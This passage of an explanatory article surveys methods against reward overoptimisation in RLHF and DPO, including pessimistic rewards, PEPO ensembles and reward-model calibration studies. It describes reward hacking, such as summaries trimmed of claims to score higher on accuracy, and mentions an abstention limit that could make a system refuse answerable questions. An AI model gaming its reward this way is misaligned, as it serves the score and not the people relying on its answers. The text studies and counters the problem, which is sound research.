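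On Reddit summaries, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n answers against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The resulting model moved far from its starting point but still generally matched or beat existing methods. They conclude that the KL penalty is too pessimistic about some good policies because it penalizes distance from the data in itself.

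*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from another adversary. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features h, which come from inside the reward model. The adversary may change the weights by any Δ that satisfies ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B, where Σ records how the features vary among the original model's answers. The worst change lowers the answer's reward by

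√B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

If two features are uncorrelated and one normally varies a tenth as much as the other, a one-unit change in that feature incurs ten times the penalty. The adversary has the most freedom where ordinary answers provide the least information about the reward, as with the weight on lava. The penalty doesn't depend on disagreement among reward models, so it still applies where all the models in an ensemble would agree. But it also penalizes good answers that are unfamiliar, which is the same problem as with the pot of gold.

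### A cautious ensemble without a reward model

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. The trained model implies a reward for each answer, which depends on how much more probable the answer is than it was under the original model. DPO also overoptimises, and Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case rule to DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

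The PEPO method splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one version of the language model on each. It weights each answer by the lowest probability that any version gives it, after an adjustment that puts the versions on a common scale for each prompt. Ignoring that adjustment, suppose three versions give one answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05, and another answer 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The first answer has the higher average probability, but its weight is 0.05 and the second's is 0.30, so the system is six times as likely to give the second.

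Rescaling these weights would require listing every possible answer, which nobody can do. The system instead draws an answer from one version and accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's weight divided by the probability that version assigns to that answer. If it rejects the answer, it tries again.

Barla and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of prompts and answers are finite, PEPO with enough comparisons does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO requires data that cover the answers of every possible policy, including bad ones. Earlier cautious versions of DPO avoided this requirement, but using them meant knowing how the answers in the dataset had been generated. Developers often don't know this, because the answers came from other companies' models.

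The proof requires L to be at least 3.5 × log(|X||A|²/δ), for |X| prompts, |A| possible answers and a failure probability of δ. Even with ten prompts, ten answers and δ = 0.05, that means at least 35 versions. The experiments used far fewer, so the theorem explains the idea behind PEPO better than it explains the results.

In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell substantially. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with three versions for a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and two for models of 7 billion. At their best points, the methods compared as follows:

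| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The other two methods are the earlier cautious versions of DPO, and they were at a disadvantage in this test because several models had written the training answers. PEPO also did well with a 34-billion-parameter model. These figures come from a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time. The exact sampling method gave better answers but took longer.

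Adding versions to the ensemble takes more computing time, and it eventually made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each version learned from less data. Splitting the data makes the versions' sampling errors independent, but a bias that runs through the whole dataset still affects every version.

### Does the disagreement measure real uncertainty?

How well a cautious rule works depends on the uncertainty estimate it uses. A reward model's predictions are *calibrated* if people prefer the first answer in about 80 percent of the pairs where the model gives it an 80 percent chance of winning. An uncertainty estimate should also give a range that contains the true probability.

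*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to produce such estimates:

- 20 small networks on top of one shared language model;
- eight versions of a language model, each with its own lightweight adapter;
- one model that runs 20 times with random parts of its final layer switched off;
- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian posterior over its weights.

The researchers trained the reward models on three sets of comparisons, with between 62,000 and 273,000 examples, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The base models had from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the researchers used the adapter and switching-off methods only on models of up to 4 billion. The main score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes. A prediction counted as confident if the reward ranges of the two answers didn't overlap.

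The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small networks scored higher on one of the training sets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for these two, which improved substantially when they started from a model already tuned to predict preferences. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

All four methods were reasonably well calibrated. On the two models examined most closely, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the ranges were off by less than 0.01. The ranges from the set of small networks became much less reliable on an untuned 32-billion-parameter model, though.

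These tests used fixed pairs of answers. The researchers deliberately didn't train a language model against the estimates, so that the complications of training wouldn't obscure the comparison. Such training moves a model towards unusual answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary answers give their highest scores to different answers. Good calibration on a benchmark therefore doesn't establish that an estimate will remain reliable during training.

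Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model maximised the members' average score, but only by about 20 percent under mean minus variance. So the variance carries some useful information, and training that leaves it out moves the model towards answers on which the members' scores differ more.

Hahami and colleagues trace part of the calibration problem to the labels. The usual training data may record an answer as a win whether 51 percent or 99 percent of people prefer it. They recommend keeping a record of how confident the annotators were and using a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities. They also suspect that a hand-tuned variance coefficient works partly because it compensates for poor calibration.

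### Unchanged answers and bland answers

A language model has to write something, so it can't stay put as an agent can at the edge of red ground. The nearest equivalent to staying put is to answer as the original model would have. Too much caution should therefore mean that training changes the model very little.

The KL penalty provides the clearest evidence of this. In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, a coefficient of 0.3 gave rewards of 0.76 for a single reward model, 0.76 for the average and 0.73 for mean minus standard deviation. At 0.01, the rewards were 2.25, 2.65 and 2.69. The strong penalty limited all three to about the same reward, which fits Hahami and colleagues' point that the rules converge when the KL penalty is heavy. With the weaker penalty, the cautious rule did not lower the reward.

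In best-of-n sampling, the minimum had a slightly lower win rate than the average, by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 points on assistant answers, but it still beat a single reward model. An ensemble of five similar models is unlikely to include a far-fetched hypothesis, like the one at the red ground, that rates every useful answer as bad. The worst-case rule can therefore still select useful answers, but because the models are similar, it can miss errors they share.

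Bland answers did appear in the third task, where the reward checked whether a document supported its summary. Training made the summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors. The reward caused this by measuring accuracy without giving credit for being informative. All the ensemble's members rewarded the vaguer summaries, and the ensemble used the plain average of their scores, so the blandness did not come from an overly cautious rule for combining them.

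Eisenstein and colleagues tracked length and detail only for the average and individual members, so their results don't show whether the minimum or a variance penalty makes answers blander. Win rates can't show this either if the judge favours safe, generic answers.

PEPO could make caution visible to the user. Its exact sampling method needs more attempts when the versions share no probable answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could reply that it doesn't know after a set number of failed attempts. That would be equivalent to staying put. However, a low limit would make the system refuse questions it could have answered well.
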